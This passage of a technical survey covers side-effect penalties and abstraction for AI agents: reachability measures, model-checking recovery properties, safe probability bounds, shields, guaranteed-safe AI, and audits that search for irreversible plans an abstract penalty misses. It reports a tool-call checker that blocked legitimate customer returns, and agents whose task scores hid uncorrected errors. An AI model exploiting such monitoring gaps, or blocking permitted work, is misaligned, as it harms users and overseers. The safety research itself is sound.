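The check raised success in all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, and the gain was statistically significant in five. On Wall, it reduced CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It gave no significant gain in the other six combinations, and success was lower in five of them. Even with the check, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65% when CEM searched for 60 rounds instead of 30.

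In all these failures, the agent misses its goal but does no irreversible damage. An adversarial plan leaves the agent on the wrong side of a wall or a cube in the wrong place, and the agent can often try again. Under the standard protocol for Wall, which stops each search after ten rounds, CEM solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and a total of 88% after a second. The study used no side-effect penalty, and the round-trip check would pass a plan that destroys an archive missing from the model, because the plan's actions fit its predicted movements perfectly.

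### Embeddings that mix intact and broken states

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) comes closest to a joint test. Hu built four small simulated worlds, each with one kind of irreversible event: a cup tipping over, an agent walking off a cliff, a box getting stuck against a wall, or a pole falling. Hu trained encoders on 50,000 random steps in each world, using three established training methods. When Hu plotted the embeddings of upright and tipped cups at 200 positions, the two were mixed together under all three methods.

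With a goal 40 steps away, planners that used these embeddings failed in 38 to 52% of trials with the cup and 41 to 76% with the cliff, mostly because of an irreversible event (the cup tipped or the agent fell). Hu then replaced the learned predictor with exact predictions from the simulator. For two of the training methods, the failure rates were still 46% and 54% with the cup and about 42% with the cliff. The fault therefore lay in how the embeddings measured closeness to the goal.

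Hu's alternative is a one-way distance between embeddings x and y:

$$d(x \rightarrow y) = \sum_i \max(y_i - x_i,\ 0)$$

The distance from x to y counts only the coordinates that increase, so the distance from an upright cup to a tipped one can be short while the distance back is long. Training shortens the distance from each state to the states that came later in the same recorded run. Because no tipped cup stands up again in the data, the return distance grows without anyone labeling tipping as irreversible. With this distance, failures at the farthest goals dropped to 0% with the cup, 1% with the cliff and 4% with the box. With the pole, they dropped only to 33%, compared with 49% to 65% for the established methods. When Hu kept the same training but made the distance symmetric, a third of the cup trials ended with a tipped cup.

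These planners had no side-effect penalty. The irreversible events prevented the agent from reaching its goal, so a planner with accurate distances had a reason to avoid them. By contrast, a robot that destroys an archive can finish its task. The result still matters for penalties that give partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. If an embedding puts tipped cups next to upright ones, such a penalty would treat a tipped cup as nearly recovered.

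Other recent planners use learned estimates of reachability directly, though again to reach goals rather than to limit side effects. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner with its published cost function succeeded 94% of the time on goals 25 steps away and 26% of the time on goals 100 steps away. With a learned reachability cost function, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. With a different predictor, whose forecasts drifted from the embeddings of real images, the same kind of cost function achieved only 34% success, compared with 70% for a simpler one based on position. In *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), adding a reachability score to the planner improved success by 4.8 percentage points on TwoRoom and 6.0 on Reacher. A side-effect penalty could use similar estimates, but the 34% result suggests that they would be unreliable wherever the model's predictions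 drift.

### A side-effect penalty with a learned encoding

The main earlier test of a side-effect penalty with a learned encoding used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread across a grid. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that measures such as attainable utility needed more research before they would work in large, changing worlds. The following year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks.

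The agent earned reward for building patterns of gray cells in marked areas or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns were often in the way, and the task reward did not depend on them. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have resulted if the agent had never acted.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one a random auxiliary reward as in the gridworlds. The researchers instead let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on the recorded screens. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one compressed each screen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned Q(s, a), the total of this reward that the agent could expect after taking action a in state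 s. The agent then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps with the reward

$$R(s,a) - \beta\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where ∅ means doing nothing and β rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects as a share of the comparison agent's | Task reward against the comparison agent's |
|---|---|---|
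| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting condition kept side effects low in the three tasks without random new cells, and lower than the attainable utility penalty did in two of them. In the task with random new cells, the agent with this cruder penalty usually earned no reward. The attainable utility penalty was the better compromise because it only lightly penalized changes the agent could easily reverse, such as moving a crate.

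The encoding could have missed a lot. Before training the autoencoder, the researchers shrank the screens by averaging neighboring pixels and converted the colors to brightness values. Color marks the green cells as fragile, so a green pattern and a differently colored one of similar brightness could have looked alike. The autoencoder then had to compress each screen into one number, and the researchers trained it only on what an agent moving at random would encounter.

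The policy learned from the game's internal record of the cells around the agent, not from the shrunken screens, so the encoding limited only the penalty. Destroying a green pattern therefore added to the penalty only if it changed how much of the encoded number the agent could collect later. The lower side-effect scores show that it often did. The researchers suspected that destroying patterns reduces the attainable value of many rewards. They didn't test which changes left the encoded number unaffected, so the remaining damage could have come from the encoding, poor estimates of Q or a weak penalty.

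Letting the autoencoder use up to 64 numbers for a more detailed encoding tended to increase side effects, apparently because the agent learned the value of the more complex rewards less well. Refining an abstraction can therefore weaken a penalty in practice, even though it preserves more information.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the same penalty by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting the penalty weight during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. As with the archive, no penalty weight helps if an action's effects don't change any of the scores.

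### Undo commands that leave something behind

Language-model agents act on software through tools, such as a command that edits a file or sends a message. A planner for such an agent needs to know which tool calls it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five reversibility classes:

- R0, no effect: the call changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1, restorable: the agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change.
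- R2, compensable: a further action leads to an acceptable equivalent state at a limited and predictable cost.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. This class also includes changes to access rights and physical objects.
- R4, irreversible: the call discloses information, destroys something beyond recovery, or has another effect that nothing can recall or make good.

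Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The tools' own annotations indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to translate these annotations into classes, which they could compare with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The classes differed for 118 of those tools, about a quarter.

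For 33 tools, the annotations implied a milder class than the registry did, including ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible but whose annotations translate to "no effect". If an agent needed approval for anything in class R2 or above, relying on the annotations would let it use 20 tools without approval that the registry places in R2 or above. It would also require approval for 41 tools that the registry places below R2.

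The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance and only one person reviewed, so these figures are not error rates. Sufi rated a separate sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings Sufi gave, 75 matched the registry. Disagreement was greatest for tools labeled restorable in the registry. Sufi agreed with that label for only one of the 31 and rated the other 30 as harder to undo.

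*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) assigns similar classes to simulated tools without testing the labels, but Waghmare and Sufi also ran some real undo procedures. They tested six tools for the version-control system Git and the database SQLite in 16 situations, each with two sets of test data. The registry classed Git's commit command, which saves a set of changes, as restorable because a soft reset can undo it. The soft reset worked in ordinary use. When the agent had committed while merging two branches, however, the reset restored the files, the staged changes and the branch's position, but not the three markers that record an unfinished merge. Without those markers, Git treats the next commit as ordinary and doesn't record that the branches were joined.

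A check that compared only files, staged changes and branch position would have reported a complete recovery. A reachability penalty that used only those three variables would likewise count the earlier state as reachable, but the soft reset doesn't reach that state in a model that also includes the merge markers. The test shows that the documented procedure doesn't restore the markers, but another procedure might.

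In SQLite, an agent can undo the creation of a table by deleting it. If the table numbers its rows automatically, deleting it leaves behind an empty internal table. The registry already listed this leftover and classed the tool as compensable, so here the test confirmed the label. In a third, more serious situation, someone else adds a row to the new table before the agent deletes it. The deletion then destroys that person's work but returns the database exactly to its original state, so a penalty that measured only the distance from that state would be 0.

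A single label can also cover situations that should be labeled differently. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain input box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three. An agent that knows only that it can reopen a tab would wrongly treat closing it as reversible in some of these cases.

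Even the detailed states in these tests were incomplete. The Git comparison omitted the log of earlier branch positions, and the SQLite comparison omitted the layout of the database file on disk. The researchers chose the situations by hand to test particular claims, and no optimizer searched for calls with a faulty undo. The study therefore shows that such gaps exist in ordinary software, but not how often an agent would find or prefer them.

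### Checking recovery before and after an action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to estimate before each tool call whether an agent could undo it. Their system uses a hand-written ontology, a structured list of which actions reverse or compensate for which others. It also rebuilds the current state at every turn from the database and the calls made so far. For each proposed call, the system looks for a sequence of undoing steps and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

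$$\phi_{\text{POLAR}}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Here π is the undoing sequence, u is a step in it, and φ is a score rather than an abstraction map. The system blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

POLAR checks some conditions for undoing against the current state, such as whether a time limit has passed. It doesn't simulate the complete state after the action or run the undoing sequence, so it couldn't discover the lost merge markers in Git unless someone had written them into the ontology. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if an author omits an irreversible effect but lists an inverse, the system can approve a harmful call.

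The experiments with POLAR don't establish that the estimates prevent damage. Six language models handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and POLAR improved the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. But in a separate airline test, a version restricted to exact inverses did about as well as the full system (a gain of 0.087 against 0.080). The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, so that version blocked nearly every call that would change something. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

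Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, test how well agents recover from errors. They collected 129 errors that language-model agents had made in three simulated environments, restored the state just after each error, and let 12 models continue from there. They scored separately whether the agent corrected the error, whether it left other protected data intact, and whether it finished the task. Before testing the models, they looked for a correction to each error themselves. They found one and ran it successfully for 57 errors, proved from the environment's code that 15 had no correction, and could not settle the remaining 57.

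A correction that someone has run is better evidence than an undo sequence that exists only in an ontology, but it covers only the chosen error and the data the benchmark protects. The search for errors compared recorded states with a reference solution, so it couldn't detect an error that changed no recorded state, such as an agent giving a customer wrong information.

Some of the impossibility proofs also depend on how much the state records. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a stock to a watchlist, and the agent instead placed an order to buy a share. The simulated exchange can cancel an order but can't delete the record of it, and the order counter never goes down, so the original state is unreachable. Most customers would probably still accept a cancelled order as a full correction.

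Task success was a poor indicator of whether damage remained. In AppWorld, an environment of simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. These runs received full marks on a score based on the task, even though the agents weren't searching for ways to hide errors.

The models also rarely used the corrections that existed. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with instructions for the repair. The researchers had found working corrections for 57 errors, but 12 of those errors were never corrected by any model. A reachability penalty assumes that an agent will take the best available route back, so it can be low for a change that the agent could undo but in practice won't.

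## What an abstraction must preserve to guarantee recovery

A penalty computed in a grouped model can be wrong about whether a robot can return, as it was when the side room locked behind the robot. Engineers have long dealt with this kind of error in model checking, where a program explores every possible behavior of a mathematical model of a hardware or software design to check whether a stated property holds. These models also group states to keep the work manageable, so the engineers had to work out which conclusions about a grouped model also hold for the detailed one. That depends on the form of the claim. An abstraction that is reliable about whether a robot ever reaches a bad state can still be wrong about whether the robot can always get back to a good one.

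### Every path and some path

The simplest models of this kind leave out probabilities and record only which states can follow which. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes the usual way to build an abstract model from groups of concrete states. The abstract model has a transition from group A to group B if at least one concrete state in A can move to a concrete state in B. Every concrete path then has an abstract counterpart, but an abstract path may have no concrete counterpart, because it can enter a group at one concrete state and leave it from another.

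These extra paths can't make a false claim about all paths look true. If no path in the abstract model leads into the street, no concrete path does either, so an extra path can only cause a false alarm. But a claim that some path exists may hold in the abstract model only because of a path the grouping added. In Piribauer and Zschuppe's example, a counter's value x goes up or down by 1 at each step. Three steps can take the counter from its starting state to x = 0 in a coarse abstraction, but not in a finer one.

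Such claims can also be unstable. Piribauer and Zschuppe show that for some systems, a designer who keeps refining the abstraction can keep switching certain claims between true and false, without ever reaching a level of detail that settles them. By contrast, once an abstraction establishes a claim about all paths, every refinement preserves it.

Computation tree logic (CTL) has a short notation for both types of claim. A means "on every path" and E means "on some path", while G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". Recoverability uses all four:

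$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,p$$

AG EF p means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a state where p holds. For the robot, p could be "the robot is in the corridor". AG covers every state the robot might reach, and EF requires a route from each one back to the corridor.

The formula is much weaker without AG. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists properties that designers could check in multi-agent AI systems. One is that the agent in charge can always reach a state in which it replies to the user, but the paper writes this with EF alone. That formula is true if a reply is possible from the starting state, even if one early mistake would make a reply permanently impossible.

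*Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) calls AG EF p a recovery property and illustrates it with an example based on a bug the researchers found in a real program. A controller raises and lowers an aircraft's landing gear according to the position of a lever. If the aircraft loses power in flight with the gear up, the controller restarts in its initial state with the lever still set to "up". It then passes through two other states and can never lower the gear again unless someone switches it off and on. The bug doesn't appear in normal operation. If p means "the gear is down", EF p holds from the initial state, but AG EF p is false.

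A recovery property can also have a deadline. *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* (2021) studies whether a system can get from any bad state to a safe one within k steps. This property is closer to discounted reachability than AG EF p is.

### May-transitions and must-transitions

The abstract model of the two side rooms satisfies AG EF p when p is "in the corridor". It merges the rooms into one state, X, which has a transition to the corridor, Y, because the room with the ordinary door, x1, has one. So in the model, a robot in the locking room, x2, can also reach the corridor.

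Model checkers prevent this by keeping two lists of transitions. A may-transition leads from group A to group B if at least one concrete state in A can move into B. A must-transition leads from A to B if every concrete state in A can:

$$\text{may: } \exists a \in A\ \exists b \in B:\ a \to b \qquad\qquad \text{must: } \forall a \in A\ \exists b \in B:\ a \to b$$

*Abstract Model Repair* (2015) explains that a checker uses may-transitions to establish claims about all paths and must-transitions to establish claims that some path exists. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) applies the same division to families of related programs and finds that the two kinds of transitions together preserve every property expressible in CTL\*, which extends CTL.

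Checking AG EF p requires both lists. The checker follows may-transitions to find every group the system might enter, then searches from each one for a chain of must-transitions to p. If such a chain exists, every concrete state in the group can reach p. If every state in A can move into B and every state in B can move into C, then every state in A can reach C, whichever state in B it passes through.

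In the side-room example, the corridor has a must-transition to X, but X has only a may-transition to the corridor, because a robot in x2 can't leave. No chain of must-transitions leads back, so the false recovery route is gone. The checker returns "unknown" rather than ruling out recovery, because the may-transition remains. Splitting X into its two rooms then shows that AG EF p is false, since x2 has no way out.

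Must-transitions are so strict that they can also miss real ways back. Suppose x1 opened only onto the corridor and x2 only onto a garden, from which the robot could walk to the corridor. The robot could recover from either room, but X would have no must-transition to the corridor or the garden. Splitting a group can have the same effect. If all eight states of the landing-gear controller form one group, every state has a next state in that group, so a checker can prove that a next step always exists. Onderka and Ratschan show that this proof fails if a designer splits the group by whether the gear is up or down. Some "gear down" states can move only to "gear up" and others can't move there, so "gear down" has no must-transition.

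Some checkers solve this with must-transitions that lead to a set of groups, such as "corridor or garden". Onderka and Ratschan instead refine the inputs a system might receive, and prove that, under their conditions, refinement never loses an established result.

Distance alone can also rule out a must-transition. If a planner treats a long hallway as one place, a robot at the far end can't reach the kitchen in one step, so the hallway has no must-transition to the kitchen even though the robot could walk there. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) lets one abstract transition represent many concrete steps. If the abstract model gives a transition a high probability, there must be a policy that takes the agent from one group to the next with high probability and in few steps. Transitions in the abstract model also depend on the previous group, because the end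 at which a robot enters a hallway affects where it can go next. Tracking the previous group wouldn't separate the two side rooms, since the robot enters both from the same corridor. But no policy leads out of x2, so no accurate model can give a high probability of leaving from there.

### Bisimulation

If a designer groups only states that behave alike, may-transitions and must-transitions coincide. The exact condition is called bisimulation, a relation between the states of two models. Related states must have the same labels, meaning they agree on every basic fact that a property can mention. If one of them can move to a state, the other must be able to move to a related state. In a grouped model, all members of a group can therefore move to exactly the same groups.

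Models related in this way satisfy the same properties in the μ-calculus, which includes all of CTL. AG EF p is therefore true in the abstract model exactly when it is true in the concrete one. The two side rooms fail the test because one leads to the corridor and the other doesn't.

When actions have random outcomes, all members of a group must have the same chance of moving to each group under each action. Kandemir and Çelikok's definition of an exact abstraction requires this, along with equal rewards. An agent can then carry out the same abstract plan from any member of a group with the same chance of success. The best chance of reaching any other group is therefore the same for every member, with or without discounting, and the abstract model gives it correctly. But even small differences within a group violate the condition, such as when one room's door jams 1% of the time and another's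 jams 2% of the time.

### A penalty that never undercharges

Even when the members of a group differ, an abstract model can give bounds on what any of them can do. Let R(s; A) be the best chance of reaching group A from the concrete state s. Suppose the model supplies a lower bound L and an upper bound U with

$$L(\phi(s);A)\ \le\ R(s;A)\ \le\ U(\phi(s);A)$$

for every s and A. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, calculate bounds of this kind by treating the problem as a game. The model allows a set of possible transition probabilities for each abstract state and action. The agent chooses actions to reach its goal. For the lower bound, an adversary chooses the least favorable probabilities in the set at every step, and for the upper bound a helper chooses the most favorable ones. With a fixed time limit, the true best probability lies between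 the two results. The same reasoning extends to reachability without a time limit.

An abstraction must keep the agent's choices separate from the adversary's. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), merging them gives very loose bounds. For the side rooms, the adversary can choose x2 on every try, so the lower bound on the probability of reaching the corridor is 0.

To compute relative reachability cautiously, a designer can use the upper bound for the baseline s′ and the lower bound for the current state s:

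$$d_{\text{safe}}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S_\phi|}\sum_{A\in S_\phi}\max\big(U(\phi(s');A)-L(\phi(s);A),\ 0\big)$$

The proof takes one line. Since R(s′; A) is at most U(φ(s′); A) and R(s; A) is at least L(φ(s); A), we have

$$R(s';A)-R(s;A)\ \le\ U(\phi(s');A)-L(\phi(s);A)$$

Replacing negative values with 0 and averaging both preserve this inequality, so the safe penalty is never lower than the relative reachability penalty over the same abstract targets with concrete dynamics. It does not bound the penalty over concrete targets, which averages over a different set of states.

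The safe penalty is 0.5 when the robot enters the room that locks. The concrete dynamics give the same penalty, whereas the averaged model gave 0. But the safe penalty is also 0.5 when the robot enters the room with the ordinary door, although it has lost nothing.

This excess penalty can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot is standing in the ordinary room and the baseline is to stay there. The upper bound for reaching the corridor is 1 and the lower bound is 0, so the formula penalizes the robot by 0.5 for doing nothing. Stepping into the corridor reduces the penalty to 0, because the bounds agree there. This gives the robot a reason, unrelated to side effects, to leave the room. A designer can exempt inaction, whose true penalty under the stepwise baseline is 0, but can't exempt every other harmless act without knowing which acts are harmless.

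The three routes from room A to room B show a more serious distortion. For the version in which the archive holds the code for the door back to A, the table gives the penalty over the four tracked states under three treatments of the dynamics.

| Route | Reward | Concrete dynamics | Averaged dynamics | Safe bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratches the box | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Destroys the archive | 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
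| Harms nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The safe bounds stop the planner from destroying the archive without penalty, but the abstract state doesn't show whether a robot in B still has the code, so every trip to B gets the penalty for being stuck there. All three routes therefore get the same penalty, which no longer affects the choice between them. When β is below 12, the robot takes the route with the highest reward and scratches the box. Above 12, it stays in A, provided that inaction is exempt from the penalty. With concrete dynamics, it would have taken the harmless route for any β above 6. An upper bound on each penalty guarantees that no plan is penalized too little, but the planner can still rank the plans badly. Adding a variable for the archive would make the bounds agree and let the planner choose the harmless route again.

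The safe penalty can overestimate a loss by more when the bounds are looser, and a small change in the abstraction can tighten them considerably. In an example from *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011), a coarse abstraction of a program with a loop shows only that the best chance of reaching a goal is between 0.01 and 1. A slightly finer one shows that it is exactly 0.01. A safe penalty based on the coarse bounds could penalize an agent for losing a near-certain option that it never had.

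### Learned intervals and shields

Designers often have to estimate transition probabilities. An interval model gives each probability a range instead of a single value. It is one type of robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use such models to build shields, which are filters that restrict a learning agent to choices that keep its chance of breaking a safety rule below a given limit. At each step, the shield tracks how much of the permitted risk remains and allows a choice only if its risk stays within that amount under the worst probabilities in the set. They prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit.

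The shield can work from an abstract state if the abstraction meets conditions that amount to a worst-case form of bisimulation. All concrete states in a group must have the same labels and the same available actions. For each action, they must also have the same set of possible probabilities of leading to each group. The two side rooms violate this last condition if the model contains their true chances of exit, 1 and 0. A designer could satisfy it by giving both rooms the full range of exit chances from 0 to 1, but the shield would then have to treat both doors as possibly locked for good.

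Data can't replace these conditions. Suppose a designer merges the rooms anyway, tries "leave" 100 times from rooms picked at random, and succeeds 50 times. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use to turn counts into intervals, gives a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.60. Neither room's true probability lies in it. Even a model designed to be cautious, which assumes the worst case in this interval, would give each try at least a 0.40 chance of success. It would therefore bring back the false recovery route, because the robot would seem certain to get out eventually.

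Rare irreversible outcomes are hard to exclude even if the grouping is sound. If an action succeeds in all 100 trials, the same 95% interval still allows a failure rate of up to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of trials can prove a transition absent without a further assumption. The usual assumption is that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, 368 successes in a row rule out failure at this confidence level. But an accident with a one in 10,000 chance would break the assumption, and those trials would probably not reveal it.

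In experiments on media streaming, a gridworld and a Pacman game, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their interval-based shields met the safety requirement wherever there were enough data to build one. Shields based on single best estimates often broke it with small and moderate samples, though they tended to earn high rewards. The interval-based shields earned lower rewards when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were too small to build a shield. Three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes are too few to measure a small risk precisely, so the theorem supports the method more strongly than the tests do.

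These shields enforce rules whose violation shows up in a single run, such as never entering the street. AG EF p isn't such a rule, because one run can't show whether another route was available. To guarantee recovery, a designer could calculate the lower bound on the probability of getting back from each abstract state, label every state below some threshold as bad, and have the shield keep the agent out of them.

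### When refinement doesn't tighten the bounds

Gracia and Lahijanian show that repeatedly splitting the groups and recalculating may never fix loose bounds. They study systems with continuous states, such as the temperature of a room, which an abstraction divides into cells. The bounds converge on the true best probability if the model's ambiguity vanishes as the cells shrink. Ambiguity means the largest distance between two sets of transition probabilities that the model allows for the same cell and action. One common way of building interval models doesn't meet this condition.

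A simplified case shows why. Suppose random noise is equally likely to carry a robot to any point in a hallway, and the model divides the hallway into 100 cells and the noise into 100 equally likely parts. Each part could put the robot in either of two neighboring cells. For a typical cell, no part is certain to put the robot there and two parts might, so the interval model gives the cell a probability between 0 and 2%. The true chance of landing in the left half of the hallway is about a half, but an adversary can put nearly all the probability on the 50 cells there, or none of it. With 200 cells and 200 parts of noise, the range for each cell shrinks to between 0 and 1%, but the left half now has 100 cells, so the bounds on landing there hardly change.

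A set-valued model also records which pair of cells each part of the noise can reach. An adversary can then move each part by at most one cell, so the chance of landing in the left half is uncertain by only about 1 percentage point. Doubling the number of cells halves that uncertainty. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that their set-valued models always converge, while the interval models they examine can stay at the useless bounds of 0 and 1. This happens when an action spreads nearby states apart, so the outcomes from one cell don't fit inside another cell of the same size.

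They also compared the two in a heating problem, where a controller has 20 steps to bring a temperature to within a quarter of a degree of 21 and must keep it between 19 and 22 throughout. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued bounds were within 2 percentage points of each other, but the interval bounds hadn't improved. Other ways of building interval models do converge for simpler dynamics, so the result concerns this one procedure rather than intervals in general. A safe penalty built with this procedure could remain too large by the same amount after every refinement.

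All of this assumes that someone has a complete model of the system and has marked the regions that matter. Refinement here only divides known quantities more finely, so it cannot reveal a variable missing from the original model.

### What an exact abstraction still omits

In the original three-route example, the archive is unrelated to the door. The four-state model of that example is an exact abstraction in Kandemir and Çelikok's sense, so it is also a bisimulation for the robot's location and the box. Every may-transition is a must-transition, the upper and lower bounds are equal, and the ambiguity is 0.

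The four-state model therefore correctly predicts everything about location and the box, including that the robot can always get back to A and that the box stays clean on the archive route. The safe penalty for destroying the archive is exactly 0, which is also correct as a measure of lost access to the four tracked states, but the planner still destroys the archive.

The owner cares about the property AG EF p, where p is "the archive is intact". The four-state model cannot express this property because it has no label for the archive. If a designer adds that label to the eight-state model, the four groups stop being a bisimulation, since each contains states with different labels. Bisimulation guarantees that an abstraction preserves everything about the labels, but only the labels the designer has chosen.

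Onderka and Ratschan's method permits a compromise, because a label can have the value "unknown" in an abstract state. A designer could give the archive a label without tracking its state. A checker then couldn't prove that the archive remains recoverable, so a planner that required this proof wouldn't take the archive route. But the harmless route ends in the same abstract state, so the planner couldn't prove it safe either. The designer would see from the unknown label that something is missing, but the robot would stay at home until someone refined the model.

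Bounds and must-transitions can remove a false recovery route without refining the abstraction, though they penalize some actions too heavily. Only refinement can add a missing distinction, by splitting an abstract state or adding a variable.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a model of the world. Their systems would have three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. They argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance because testers may miss a serious fault.

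Under their definition, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. For people and other things that are hard to predict, the model can list a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. This is also the right way to treat recovery, provided that the set represents uncertainty and not choices open to the agent. For example, a robot that needs a passer-by to let it out of a locked room counts as able to recover only if the passer-by opens the door under every behavior in the set.

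Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a complete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Any workable proposal has to allow this, but it also allows the model to omit the archive. If the specification requires only that the robot injure nobody and stay in the house, a world model without archives satisfies the definition, because the archive is irrelevant to that specification. They rank models verified as sound abstractions of physical law near the top of their scale of world models, but even a model that included every sheet of paper in the archive would protect none of them unless the specification covered them.

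Critics of the framework object that a proof is always about a model, and that no proof covers what the most detailed model leaves out. Some also doubt that anyone could construct a useful over-approximation of something like human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, by pointing out that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

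$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a thousand, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The calculation is sound, but the model cannot provide a value of ε for variables that nobody has considered.

They also reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such reliability would show that accurate world models are possible. This is persuasive about an AI that sets out to seize power, since it would need to model the people it has to overcome, but less so about side effects. The robot can plan its trip well without a model of the archive, so its competence is not evidence that anyone has modeled what the trip might destroy.

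Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the framework's best answer to the critics, and it holds for the robot, because anyone can read the two variables in the four-state model and see that the archive isn't among them. That would be much harder with a learned encoding of several hundred numbers. But the reader has to know the archive exists and think to check for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to monitor the world model while the system runs, but a monitor that compares the robot's predicted location and box with the real ones would not raise an alarm if the archive burned.

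## Searching for hidden irreversible plans to audit an abstraction

A designer who reads through a list of variables has to think of the archive unaided. Before the robot does anything, the designer can get help from a program that searches for plans that look harmless under the abstract penalty but do permanent damage under a closer check. The same kind of search makes a strong planner dangerous, but here it runs where it can't hurt anything.

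### The audit problem

Write d_A(π) for the penalty of plan π in the abstract model and d_C(π) for its penalty in the concrete model. The audit looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ d_C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_A(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the largest abstract penalty the designer considers negligible. When ε is 0, the penalty gap of any qualifying plan equals its concrete penalty.

An ε of 0 can be too strict, because a planner will accept some penalty for enough reward. Suppose the best plan with no abstract penalty earns r₀ and no plan earns more than r_max. Then the planner never chooses a plan with an abstract penalty above (r_max − r₀)/β. If a harmless route earns 6 points, other routes earn up to 9, and β is 8, this limit is 0.375. An audit with ε set to 0.375 therefore covers every plan that the planner could prefer to the harmless route.

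The formula leaves out reward, so the search can return damage that the robot currently has no reason to cause, such as slashing the painting in the unused room. Finding such damage is useful if the designer plans to reuse the penalty for other tasks. For a single task, the designer can require plans to score at least as well as the best harmless one.

The search also has to cover concrete actions. In the model that merges the two side rooms, "enter a side room" is one action, so a search over abstract plans can't pick the door that locks. A search over concrete actions tries both doors and finds the gap of 2/3.

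Engineers test cars and aircraft in a similar way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In the survey, failures come from disturbances in the environment, and a probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. A side-effect audit instead searches over the agent's own plans, which the planner picks by score rather than at random. The failure most worth finding is therefore the highest-scoring plan that fails, however unlikely that plan would be under random choice.

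### Where the concrete penalty comes from

The audit needs a way to evaluate plans that doesn't rely on the abstract model. A finer simulator is the most convenient option because it can replay many plans and calculate d_C for each. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) makes this kind of comparison between a design model and its implementation. Both start from the same conditions and receive the same inputs, and the search is for the inputs that make their behavior differ most.

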